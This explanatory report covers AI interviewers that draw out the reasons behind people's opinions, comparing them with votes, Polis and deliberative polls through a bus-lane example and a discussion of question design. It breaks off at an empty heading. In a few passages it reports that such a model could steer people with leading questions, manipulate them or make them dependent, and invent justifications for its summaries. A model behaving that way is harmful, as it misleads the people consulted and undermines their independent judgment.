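# AI systems that ask people for the reasons behind their opinions instead of counting votes

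## What it means to ask for reasons instead of counting votes

Some AI systems, called AI interviewers, ask people for the reasons behind their opinions. A person says what they think of a policy, and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text in reply to text) asks why, then bases its next question on the answer. The reasons may go to a government, a political party or a group with a decision to make. They may also go back to the person who gave them, who can use them to work out where they stand. Polls and ballots, by contrast, count how many people favour each option.

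In a hypothetical case, a town council wants to turn 400 metres of a main road into a bus lane and puts the plan to a vote. Rosa and Henrik both vote no. The ballot records two votes against, so a councillor could reasonably infer that neither wants a bus lane.

An interviewer could ask Rosa and Henrik what is wrong with the plan and whether any change would make it acceptable. Rosa would say that the lane takes away the parking outside her mother's flat, and that she would accept it if there were two reserved bays round the corner. Henrik would say that the lane stops short of the junction where the buses get stuck, and that he would vote for a lane that reached it. The council would then have two possible amendments, though they conflict, since a longer lane probably removes more parking. None of this is in the tally. However, the council can't learn from two conversations how many residents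 are like Rosa and how many are like Henrik.

An opinion is a view about some matter, in this case that the plan is bad. A preference is a ranking of options. Henrik ranks a long lane first, no lane second and the short lane last, while Rosa ranks no lane first, the short lane second and a long lane last. They agree only in ranking no lane above the short lane, which is the only comparison on the ballot. A vote is a choice that someone registers under a rule that determines how it will count. Vote aggregation combines many people's choices or ratings into one result by a fixed rule, such as majority.

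A reason, or ground, is a consideration that a person offers, or would accept on reflection, as supporting an opinion. The definition includes reasons accepted on reflection because people often have not stated their reasons, or even worked them out, before somebody asks. Elicitation is drawing out reasons by asking questions. A considered opinion is one that a person holds after thinking about the reasons and the alternatives. Rosa's vote may not have expressed a considered opinion if she first thought of the reserved bays during the interview.

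Real people with similar positions can have different things on their minds, though the evidence is less tidy than the case of Rosa and Henrik. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) analysed AI-led interviews about migration with 571 people in Germany, who also filled in a standard survey. On an 11-point scale from easier to more restricted immigration, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the market-liberal FDP about 6.5. The researchers split the interview transcripts into short segments and labelled each by topic. Social cohesion took up 19% of the segments from SPD supporters and 9% of those from FDP supporters, a difference that the scale scores could not have shown. The two groups' average positions were still more than a point apart, and Wuttke and colleagues offer the contrast as an exploratory illustration.

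### Reasons that justify and causes that explain

"Why do you think that?" can mean either "What supports that view?" or "How did you come to hold it?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) separates justifying reasons from explanatory ones with the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and superstitiously believes that this will help to destroy them. His hatred and superstition explain his action but do nothing to justify it.

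Philosophers usually also distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons, as the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. Normative reasons favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, while motivating reasons are the ones the person acting takes to favour it and acts on. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difference by imagining someone who jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The jumper has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is also an excellent normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate the jumper.

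The same goes for opinions. Suppose the council has already promised the reserved bays, but Rosa has not heard. Her worry about parking is still her ground for voting no, but a well-informed observer would give it little weight. Suppose also that she first turned against the plan because a neighbour she trusts was furious about it. The neighbour's anger would be a cause of her opinion, but she might never think to offer it as a ground. Wuttke and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical respondent, whose opposition to immigration turns out under questioning to be a norm she absorbed from her family and never really examined. A reason in the sense defined above can therefore be a poor one, and even a sincere reason can have little to do with how the opinion arose. This second possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to know what moves people.

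### Four kinds of system

Software that gathers opinions can count Rosa's vote, store whatever she writes, ask her more, or try to change her mind.

Polis, an open-source web application that governments and civic groups have used since the 2010s, counts votes as an ordinary online poll does, although at first sight it looks more like a conversation. Its makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describe the procedure in *Polis*. Participants write short statements in their own words. Other participants see these one at a time, in a partly random order, and can click agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements and fills each remaining gap with that statement's average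 vote. Then it reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups.

To find common ground, Polis estimates for each group $g$ and statement $c$ the probability that a member of the group agrees:

$$P_{\text{agree}}(g,c)=\frac{1+N_{\text{agree}}(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}$$

Here $N_{\text{agree}}$ is the number of group members who agreed with the statement and $N$ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when there are no votes yet. The consensus score is the product of these probabilities over all the groups. Suppose a town has one opinion group of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on every statement. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 820 supporters and scores about 0.10. If 60% of each group agree, it has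 only 600 supporters but scores about 0.36. Multiplying therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one, which simple majority would allow.

In 2015 the organisers of vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part. They split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. A yes-or-no referendum would not have shown that agreement. Many of the statements also gave reasons, such as unfair competition with taxis, but only about 100 people wrote one. The others only clicked on responses such as "agree", which didn't show why they held their views. If Henrik posted "The lane is too short to help", Rosa could agree, disagree or pass, but her mother's parking would not come up.

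The anthropologist Janet Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, likewise places Polis closer to the tradition of aggregating judgments than to discussion. She reports that a Dutch civic association stopped using it after one trial because its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements on which the software had found consensus. Connor found no other public complaint like this. She also writes that Polis does not currently use language models, but slides by Simon Wright show a version 2.0, with a test example in which a model writes up the results. Such a model helps readers of the report but does not ask voters follow-up questions.

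Free-text systems let people write whatever they like, including any reasons they want to give. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, for example, uses opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions to test how well language models summarise a crowd's views. But if Rosa types only "parking", nobody finds out whose parking she means or what would replace it.

An AI interviewer would ask follow-up questions, which a text box can't do. In the rest of this report, "asking for reasons" means asking with follow-up.

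A chatbot that argues for a conclusion may also ask questions to find the argument most likely to persuade Rosa. A question can also be an argument itself, such as "Don't you think bus passengers matter more than parked cars?" Designers of AI interviewers try to rule such questions out. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, instructed their model to stay neutral, take no position and follow up without steering people towards an answer.

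One product can do several of these jobs. *DELIBERATION.IO*, by Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, presents an open-source platform of the same name with separate modules for rating scales, free text, votes on other people's comments, and questions from a language model. An organiser can drag the modules into any order. For Rosa, the important thing is which module she is looking at.

### Where the practice comes from

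The oldest model is Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues asks people what courage or justice is and keeps asking until their answer contradicts something else they believe. Socratic dialogue now means questioning that leads people to examine their own view without telling them what to conclude, though Plato's Socrates often steered people more than this. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, apply a similar standard to software for citizens' assemblies. They favour prompts that get participants to state their own values and notice tensions between them. They warn against chatbots that infer a participant's position from demographic data, because the participant then skips the self-examination.

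The method comes from social scientists' semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a guide with a few main questions and improvises follow-ups, known as probes. Each interview takes a trained person's time, so interview studies have tended to stay small, while surveys have reached thousands of people. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who asked in 1944 how to reconcile the scale of surveys with the depth of interviews.

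The idea of measuring a public's considered opinions owes much to the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin first described in 1988. As Fishkin and Luskin explain it, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then talk in small groups under trained moderators and attend sessions with competing experts and politicians, after which the organisers survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large deliberative poll on climate change, with nearly 1,000 people in 104 online groups and an automated moderator that managed the queue of speakers and prompted silent participants. AI interviews can also be used to study considered opinions,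 but a one-to-one interview need not supply briefing materials and includes no other participants who might disagree.

Language models mainly lowered the cost of asking people for their reasons. An AI interviewer can ask a thousand people individual follow-up questions in the same afternoon, and it doesn't need a large model to do so. Guven and colleagues ran theirs on their own computers, using a freely available model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. The method has since spread beyond universities, and Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, has its own AI interviewer.

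### How an experiment measures the effect of questions

To find out whether an interviewer affects the people it questions, researchers need a comparison. In a randomized experiment, they assign people by chance to either the treatment or the control condition, the comparison group that gets no treatment or a different one. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody measured. If their averages later differ by more than luck would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

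Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 45 students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer. The AI malfunctioned on the first day, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day, leaving 41. Dropping interviews after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, so they repeated the analysis without any interviews from that day and reached the same conclusions. They detected no difference between the AI and human interviews in how specific the students' answers were, rated on a five-point scale. With only about twenty students in each group, however, they could not rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point.

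The choice of control condition matters just as much. Pei and colleagues compared Socratic questions from a language model with several alternatives, including a reflective paragraph and grammar correction. If people who answered Socratic questions gave more thoughtful arguments than people who did nothing, the extra time they spent on the text might explain the difference. That explanation is less likely if they also did better than people whose grammar the software had corrected.

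Experiments measure opinions on all sorts of scales, and Cohen's d makes the results comparable. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{treatment}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

The spread $s$ is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from its group's average. Cohen's version pools both groups to calculate it, while Pei and colleagues use a variant that divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone. Suppose residents rate the bus lane from 0 to 10, those who talked to an interviewer average 5.5, the control group averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2.5. Then d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small; 0.5 counts as medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average interviewed resident scores higher than about 58% of the control group. Because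 d compares averages, it can also hide opposing changes in opinion. If the interview made Rosa two points more hostile to the lane and Henrik two points friendlier, their changes would cancel out in the group's average.

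## The case for collecting reasons, and what votes protect

The ballot on the bus lane hid two possible amendments. Cases like this suggest a general argument for interviewing people before a decision:

1. Votes hide why people agree or differ.
2. Their reasons bear on which decision is right, or at least on which decision they can accept.
3. AI interviewers can collect reasons from very large numbers of people.
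4. So a decision process should collect reasons.

All three premises are defensible, though each needs some qualification. The conclusion is more modest than it may look, because a council can collect reasons without basing its decisions on them.

### Would a better ballot be enough?

A sceptic could say that the problem is this particular ballot. The council could have listed four options (no lane, the short lane, the short lane with two reserved bays, and the long lane) and asked residents to rank them. Rosa and Henrik would then have revealed their amendments without explaining anything. Residents also write to newspapers and speak at public meetings, so the council would probably hear some reasons anyway.

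But somebody has to think of the reserved bays before they can go on a ballot, and Rosa may not have thought of them until the interviewer asked. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a similar criticism of polls in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* and extend it to deliberative polls, where the organisers still fix the options in advance. Public meetings reveal only the reasons of the people who attend.

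A longer ballot can also be counted in more than one way. Revel and Pénigaud imagine seven voters ranking three candidates. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If a first place instead earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, then b wins with 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 points to a's 4 × 2 = 8. The rankings can't show which rule is better. If a's four supporters told an interviewer that they would be almost as happy with b, that would be some reason to prefer the points. If they said b would ruin them, that would be a reason to count only first places.

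### Why a council should care about reasons

A more principled objection to the second premise is that a council should do what residents want, whether or not they have good reasons for wanting it. On this view, Rosa does not have to defend her vote for it to count. Her reasons may be interesting, but they have no bearing on the decision.

Reasons are worth collecting partly because what people want often depends on what they believe. If the council has already promised the reserved bays and Rosa has not heard, a letter could change her mind, but the council could not tell that from the tally. Reasons also matter to the losing side. Deliberative democrats think that legitimate decisions come from a public exchange of reasons, and they want decisions that the people bound by them could accept on grounds of their own. Henrik might put up with a short lane if the council explained why the lane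 could not reach the junction, but the council can only do that if it knows the junction was his complaint.

This doesn't entitle the council to discount votes whose reasons it finds weak. If it threw out Rosa's "no" as out of date instead of telling her about the bays, it would be replacing her judgment with its own.

### Three councillors and two conditions

Perhaps the council could go further and decide by the reasons themselves. A small example shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose that three councillors agree to build the lane if, and only if, it would make the buses noticeably faster and the town can replace the lost parking nearby. They answer as follows:

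| Councillor | Faster buses? | Replaceable parking? | Build the lane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | yes | yes | yes |
| Bram | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

Although each councillor's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. The council accepts both conditions and has agreed that together they are enough to justify building, but it refuses to build.

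Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma and show that it arises well beyond courts. In their court case, the judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. The defendant is not liable if the judges vote on liability directly, but is liable if they vote on the two conditions separately. List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. The workers consider whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though every claim has a two-to-one majority. If the group followed those majorities, it would give up the pay rise against every member's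 wishes.

The pattern need not be rare. If each councillor were independently equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers, it would appear in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. With thousands of such voters, it would appear about a quarter of the time, because both conditions would win majorities that often, while only about 25% of voters would accept both. Real opinions aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

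A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem either. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of individually rational judgments, treat all members alike, apply the same method to every proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

A record of reasons would still help the council. The final vote shows only that the lane lost. The table also shows that Bram and Carla object to different things and that each rejects the other's objection. The council can see from it that the result would reverse if a traffic trial convinced Carla or a parking survey convinced Bram.

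But with the same table, the council would build the lane if it voted on the conditions and reject it if it voted on the conclusion. List and Pettit also mention the option of keeping the "no" and overruling the majority on one of the conditions. The choice depends on whether the council cares more about a consistent public justification or about following its members' votes on each question. A court has a strong reason to care about consistency, since later courts will rely on its grounds. An elected council may have more reason to follow its members' final verdict.

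Deciding by reasons also gives people a motive to misstate them. Bram wants no bus lane. If the council votes on the conditions, he can get his way by falsely claiming that the buses would not be any faster, which reverses the majority on that condition. He has less to gain from lying to an interviewer who collects reasons only to inform the council.

### Who would read ten thousand interviews?

Asking thousands of people why they hold their views is now cheap. Using the answers is harder, because they may be too vague to act on even when there are plenty of them. Revel and Pénigaud note that, as of early 2025, the AI systems for drafting group statements had worked only with small groups. The Habermas Machine had groups of about five people. Another system took in 100 people but split them into groups of at most 20, because its model could not read more text at once. Newer models can read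 much more, which makes it easier to fit everyone's words in but doesn't guarantee that the model gives each person's words the same attention.

People also have to be able to use the results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that public bodies need staff who understand AI and open platforms that make them less dependent on private vendors. It expects the democratic gains from AI to remain partial, fragile and unevenly spread without these changes.

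*The Algorithmic Hand* raises a more basic difficulty: large majorities routinely fail to change policy. A council that can ignore 6,000 signatures can also ignore 6,000 interviews, however well they are summarised. The paper therefore recommends using AI to turn agreement into coordinated pressure on institutions rather than to host mass conversations. The three premises of the argument for collecting reasons show that reasons would help a council that wants to use them, but they don't give an unwilling council any incentive to do so.

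### What votes protect

A willing council that could learn so much from interviews might wonder why it also needs a ballot. Revel and Pénigaud take up this question with Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer briefly interviews one chosen citizen and then works out who should govern. They ask whether a government that followed accurate AI summaries of what everybody wanted would be more democratic than an elected one, and conclude that it would not, largely because of what a ballot does for the person casting it.

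Rosa decides how to vote, and everyone can see that her vote counts the same as anyone else's. If she gives an interview instead, a language model sets how much weight her parking problem gets against Henrik's junction, and neither of them can inspect how. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people cannot give informed consent to rules they don't understand. They also admit that equal votes don't guarantee equal consideration. A minority that loses 60 to 40 every time has had its full share of votes, but its concerns may never have been addressed, and a record of reasons could help with that.

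Secrecy protects people from pressure. An employer who wants the lane can't punish Henrik for voting against it without knowing how he voted, and nobody can reliably buy a vote that the seller cannot prove. Interviews are much harder to keep secret, even without names. Rosa's neighbours would recognise her from the sentence about her mother's flat. Someone who had taken a bribe could include an agreed phrase in an answer to prove to the person paying that the answer was theirs.

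John Stuart Mill, however, argued in 1861 that a vote is a public trust and that people should, as a rule, cast it in the open, where others can criticise them for selfishness. Revel and Pénigaud describe this as a trade-off, since secret voting protects people from coercion while public voting makes them accountable. The case for openness is weaker for Rosa than for a councillor, because her single vote is her only power over other people, who may have a good deal of power over her.

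Anyone can also check a vote count. If two rival parties count the same thousand paper ballots, they should get the same number, and they can recount if they don't. If they each ask a language model to summarise the same thousand interviews, they may get different but reasonable summaries. They could ask the model to trace its conclusions back to particular interviews, but Revel and Pénigaud warn that models can invent such explanations.

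Finally, a voter doesn't have to explain her vote. Rosa might oppose the lane because of an illness she hasn't told anyone about, or because of a hunch she can't put into words. An interviewer can let her skip questions, but if the council gives more weight to opinions that come with reasons, she has to give up some influence to keep her privacy.

### Does asking for reasons favour the articulate?

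People with more education or higher social status are often better at explaining themselves. The political scientist Lynn Sanders made this a central objection to deliberative democracy in *Against Deliberation* (1997), citing studies of American juries in which higher-status jurors tended to talk more and have more influence. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in the 1990s that the usual standards of good argument favor calm, general and orderly speech, which comes more easily to people with privileged backgrounds. Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to build a case, and Young wanted storytelling, rhetoric and greeting to count as political communication too. Astier likewise writes in *Enhancing Deliberation Through AI* that deliberative settings have usually failed to include people who struggle with formal argument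 and rhetoric.

An AI interviewer removes part of this problem. Rosa doesn't have to speak in front of a confident neighbour, and the interviewer can follow up a one-word answer. Revel and Pénigaud make a much stronger claim, that people of any educational or social background could take part equally, by voice or in writing, with no risk that rhetorical skill would give anyone undue influence.

That seems too strong. Private interviews replace the audience of neighbours with a language model that summarises what people said, and a retired lawyer's 600 polished words may well shape the summary more than Rosa's twelve. On a ballot, each would have one vote. Revel and Pénigaud themselves list stereotyping and the flattening of distinctive language among the known faults of AI summaries. A summary with those faults could easily lose the personal testimony that Sanders wanted people to hear.

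In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had participants prepare for an online discussion of a policy by talking to a questioning chatbot, writing answers to similar questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. They then scored the quality of each person's contributions. Compared with the video, solitary writing mainly raised the scores of people who were already near the top, while the chatbot raised scores across the whole range. So follow-up questions may help people who get little from a blank text box. But the scoring system gives credit for well-developed justifications, the kind of standard Sanders and Young objected to. The chatbot may have helped people to argue in that style without making anyone more willing to listen to people who argue differently.

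Votes also help people who act together. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises proposals for deliberation by randomly chosen citizens for treating politics as reasoned argument among disinterested individuals. A tenants' association can win a vote by getting its members to the polling station, even if few of them could explain its policy well. Their numbers might matter much less in a collection of individual interviews.

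### Agreements that depend on not asking why

Asking for reasons can also break up an agreement that already exists. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that courts and societies rely on "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. People may all want to protect endangered species, for example, though some believe humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope for new medicines. They can pass a law together without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thinks deciding narrowly also shows respect for the losers, because it doesn't tell them their deepest convictions are wrong.

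The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about the drafting of human rights in the 1940s. When someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the supporters replied that they did agree, provided nobody asked them why.

The bus lane could depend on an agreement like this. Suppose shopkeepers support it because they expect buses to bring customers, while a campaign group supports it as a first step towards closing the town centre to cars, which the shopkeepers would hate. If the council publishes everyone's reasons, the shopkeepers may turn against the lane, and it may lose even though both groups still like the lane itself.

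This might not be a bad result. The shopkeepers could reasonably claim a right to know what their allies were planning. In the endangered-species case, though, the supporters merely have different values, not hidden plans. Publishing their reasons would give them something to quarrel about without telling them anything they need to know. A council could limit the damage by collecting reasons privately and publishing only the amendments that would win people over.

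Revel and Pénigaud are more hopeful about exposing reasons. They wonder whether people would be as divided over abortion or immigration if they could see one another's underlying reasons without the party labels. They think shared reasoning can re-emerge in citizens' assemblies, but they call their question largely speculative. Both effects are plausible, and neither Sunstein's argument nor theirs includes data on which is more common.

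### Revel and Pénigaud's compass

Revel and Pénigaud's larger argument starts from the idea that the collective will is indeterminate, meaning that what "the people" want can't be separated from the method of finding out. A secret vote and a public vote on the same question may have different results, and neither is simply the real one. Any method can provide at most a "reasonable representation", which responds to actual changes in opinion but may still be wrong.

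They judge such representations by two criteria. The mirror criterion is that citizens should be able to recognise themselves in the result. The reflective criterion is that they should first have weighed what they want against other values, including other people's. An ordinary poll can meet the mirror criterion but not the reflective one, because it records whatever people think when the pollster calls. A deliberative poll meets both, though with a fixed set of options. One objection to the reflective criterion is that citizens haven't asked anyone to improve them.

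Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called an AI Reflector to meet both criteria with open questions. In the first step, reflective elicitation, people privately write what they think about an open question. A language model then prompts them to reflect and may offer arguments, testimonies or contradictory facts. In the second step, a model combines the results into an account of where people agree and where their differences can't be reconciled.

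They hope that reflective elicitation will produce better-informed judgments that take more account of other people. They also expect it to leave people freer to define the problem themselves and to avoid the pressure to conform that can arise in groups. More people could take part than in a citizens' assembly, where typically only about 8 to 13% of those invited accept. But they think assemblies are clearly better in one respect, because members get to know one another and take responsibility for their proposals, while the users of an AI Reflector never become a group that could do so.

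The weak point is that a model choosing which facts and objections to show Rosa frames the issue for her, as does whoever wrote its instructions. In comparing methods, Revel and Pénigaud list the framing in an AI Reflector as "None", because people write freely. Elsewhere they warn that such a model could manipulate people or make them depend on it, and they ask for experiments with trained human facilitators to look for these effects.

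They warn against making the results binding. Besides the problems with equal weight and checking, they argue that nobody can hold a language model to account as they can an elected official, since it can produce a plausible justification for almost any result. They also warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people come to regard an AI system as wiser than themselves and may stop feeling entitled to disagree with it. Finally, they warn that politicians may use the collected reasons to justify what they had already decided, or to repackage their platforms. A mayor who was always going to build the short lane could search the interviews for the most appealing arguments and present them as what the public had asked for.

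Revel and Pénigaud therefore want these tools to serve as a compass that shows possible directions and leaves people to choose the route. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published their article in 2026 as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. A later abstract on The Living Library contains the same three warnings but presents the benefits a little more cautiously, as a question of how far the tools "might serve" as aids to discovery.

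Li and colleagues, including Revel, have since built and tested a version of the first step. In their experiment, discussions scored higher for quality among people who had talked to the chatbot than among people who had watched the video. They did not test the second step, which a council would need in order to learn what thousands of residents had said.

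## How an AI interviewer draws out reasons

An AI interviewer asks an opening question, then reads each answer and chooses the next question until it has a reason to stop. It can then summarise the person's view and ask for corrections. Existing systems differ mainly in how much of this process their designers fix in advance and how much they leave to the language model.

### The loop, step by step

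The interviewer usually opens with a broad question, which lets people choose the subject. Wuttke and colleagues' interviewer reminded people that there were no right or wrong answers, then asked a very general question about migration. If the council's interviewer began by asking Rosa about parking, nobody would know whether she would have brought it up herself.

The interviewer then has to work out what the answer means and which remaining questions it has already covered. Guven and colleagues split this work between three components, which all run on the same small model with different instructions. One checks whether the student has already answered a later question, so the interviewer can skip it. Another rewords the prepared questions to fit what the student has said, and the third writes follow-ups.

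Designs differ most in how they choose the next question. Guven and colleagues wrote the main questions themselves and let the model write only the follow-ups, so that they could justify what the interview covered. Other researchers give the model broad themes and let it write its own questions. Fixed questions make it easier to compare residents, while an interviewer that writes its own can follow Rosa into a subject the council hadn't thought of. Either way, the interviewer should ask one question at a time. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of 15 people's interviews with a chatbot, interviewees who got several questions at once answered only the first part.

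Good follow-up questions can bring out facts that people don't think to mention. OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026) describes a chatbot that asked people about their jobs. Several people who had reported a single job later told it about other income. One job seeker mentioned an offer from an airport. When the chatbot asked why they had turned it down, they said the shifts rotated and they had nobody to drop off and pick up their child. Standard employment surveys don't usually ask about job offers.

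Most AI interviewers stop at a limit their designers set, such as three follow-ups in a study described in *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute. People also get tired, and in Wuttke and colleagues' typed interviews, answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. When the researchers tried the newer GPT-5 with instructions written for GPT-4o, the interviews lost focus and included so many follow-ups that the researchers went back to GPT-4o. OpenResearch let people end the conversation by typing "STOP" or skip a question by typing "SKIP".

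The summary puts the conversation in a form a council can use, and the person interviewed can correct mistakes in it before anyone acts on them. Researchers can do some of this checking instead. Anthropic, the AI company, has used its own AI interviewer with almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. Its model picks out themes and quotations from the interviews, and researchers help validate and interpret the findings. They can check a theme against the transcripts, but only the person interviewed can confirm that a summary of their views says what they meant.

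### Six kinds of follow-up

Suppose Henrik has told the interviewer that the lane is too short to help. It could follow up in any of these ways:

| Question type | Example | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify | "Where would it need to end?" | What his words refer to | How much the point matters to him |
| Ask why | "Why does that spot matter?" | A ground he can put into words | Whether that ground produced his opinion |
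| Test on a case | "What if the lane reached the junction but ran only at rush hour?" | Where his ground stops applying | His view of cases nobody has described |
| Pose a trade-off | "Would a longer lane be worth losing 20 more parking spaces?" | Which consideration weighs more at that price | What he would choose at another price |
| Ask what would change his mind | "What would make you vote for the lane?" | Conditions, and facts he is missing | Whether he would really change his vote |
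| Raise the other side | "Some residents fear a longer lane would push cars into side streets. What do you make of that?" | Whether he has an answer to the objection | What he thought before he heard it |

When asked why they hold an opinion, people often respond with more opinions. Wuttke and colleagues sorted the argumentative moves in their interviews by type. Among each party's supporters, claims and evaluations made up 51 to 58% of the moves, anecdotes 9 to 11%, and statistics less than 2%. If Henrik replies that the junction matters because it's obviously the problem, asking him about a concrete case or a trade-off will probably draw out more of his reasons than asking "why" again.

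Trade-offs and opposing arguments have their own drawback, because they give the person new information. If the model makes up the 20 parking spaces, Henrik will be weighing a choice that doesn't exist, so the figures should come from the council. The wording also has to leave him free to dismiss the objection, or the question becomes a leading one.

### Rosa's interview

Suppose Rosa opens the interview on her phone. The interviewer asks what she thinks of the bus lane, and she types "Against. Parking." It asks whose parking she means. Rosa replies that she means her mother's, and adds that her mother is 84 and lives on the main road, and that she drives over to see her most days.

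The interviewer asks why the space has to be right outside. Rosa explains that her mother can walk only about fifty metres and has a hospital appointment every fortnight. The interviewer then asks whether any change would make the plan acceptable. Rosa hasn't considered this, but after thinking for a minute she suggests two reserved bays round the corner.

The interviewer tests the idea with a hypothetical case, asking Rosa what she would think if the bays were there but other drivers kept using them. Rosa says she would then oppose the lane again, so the bays would have to be for permit holders. The interviewer next presents a trade-off. It tells her that the lane would save passengers about four minutes at rush hour, according to the council's traffic study, and asks whether the council should choose the lane or the parking if there were room for only one. Rosa chooses the parking, though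 she isn't sure she would if the lane saved ten minutes.

The interviewer then mentions that some of the lane's supporters are older people who no longer drive, and asks Rosa for her view. She thinks it's a fair point. Her mother used to take the bus and might again if the stop stayed where it is, but Rosa doesn't know whether it will.

Finally, the interviewer shows her a summary and asks what is wrong or missing. According to the summary, Rosa wants to protect parking on the main road. She corrects this, because she doesn't mind where other people park as long as her mother can get to the car. The council receives this record:

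| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Opposes the lane as planned |
| Grounds | Her mother can walk only about fifty metres and has to reach a car for hospital appointments |
| Conditions | Would accept the lane with two permit-holder bays round the corner |
| Uncertainties | Whether the bus stop will move; whether a ten-minute saving would outweigh the parking |

Without the correction, a council might offer a new car park 300 metres away and expect Rosa to be pleased, because it would think she was defending parking in general.

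### Choosing the most informative question

An interviewer with time for only a few questions should ask the ones it will learn most from. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Let $V$ be the person's view, and suppose the interviewer gives each possible view $v$ a probability $p(v)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(V)=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the interviewer is certain of the view and highest when all the views are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer $a$:

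$$\text{EIG}(q)=H(V\mid \text{answers so far})-\mathbb{E}_a\big[H(V\mid \text{answers so far},a)\big]$$

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. The rule is to ask the question with the highest gain, update the probabilities and repeat.

Suppose a resident voted no, and the interviewer thinks four views are equally likely. The resident may oppose any bus lane on that road, or may accept one with reserved bays, one that runs only at rush hour, or one that reaches the junction. The entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the interviewer asks "Is parking your main objection?", people who want reserved bays or a rush-hour lane should say yes, and the others no. Either answer leaves two equally likely views, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the interviewer gains 1 bit of information.

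"Would you accept the lane if it reached the junction?" separates one view from the other three. There is a one-in-four chance of a yes, which would identify the person's view. A no leaves three views, with an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 1.58 \approx 1.19$ bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits. The parking question is better on average, even though the junction question could end the search at once.

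Unclear questions gain less information. If one resident in ten misread the parking question and gave the wrong answer, its gain would fall from 1 bit to about 0.53, and the junction question would be the better choice. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a person. In its illustration, asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, while asking whether the person is European gains 0.80. The answer to the metal question could go either way, but it would be nearly as hard to predict if the player already knew who the person was, so it reveals almost nothing about who they are.

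This calculation assumes that the view already exists and the interviewer only has to find it. Rosa formed her view about reserved bays only when the interviewer asked what would make the plan acceptable, and the formula has no term for a question that creates a view. The calculation can also only choose between views already on the list, so it would have missed reserved bays if nobody had thought of them beforehand, whereas an open question could still have brought them up. Instead of using this calculation, Wuttke and colleagues and Guven and colleagues give the model written instructions and let it choose the follow-up questions.

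### From GATE to calculated questions

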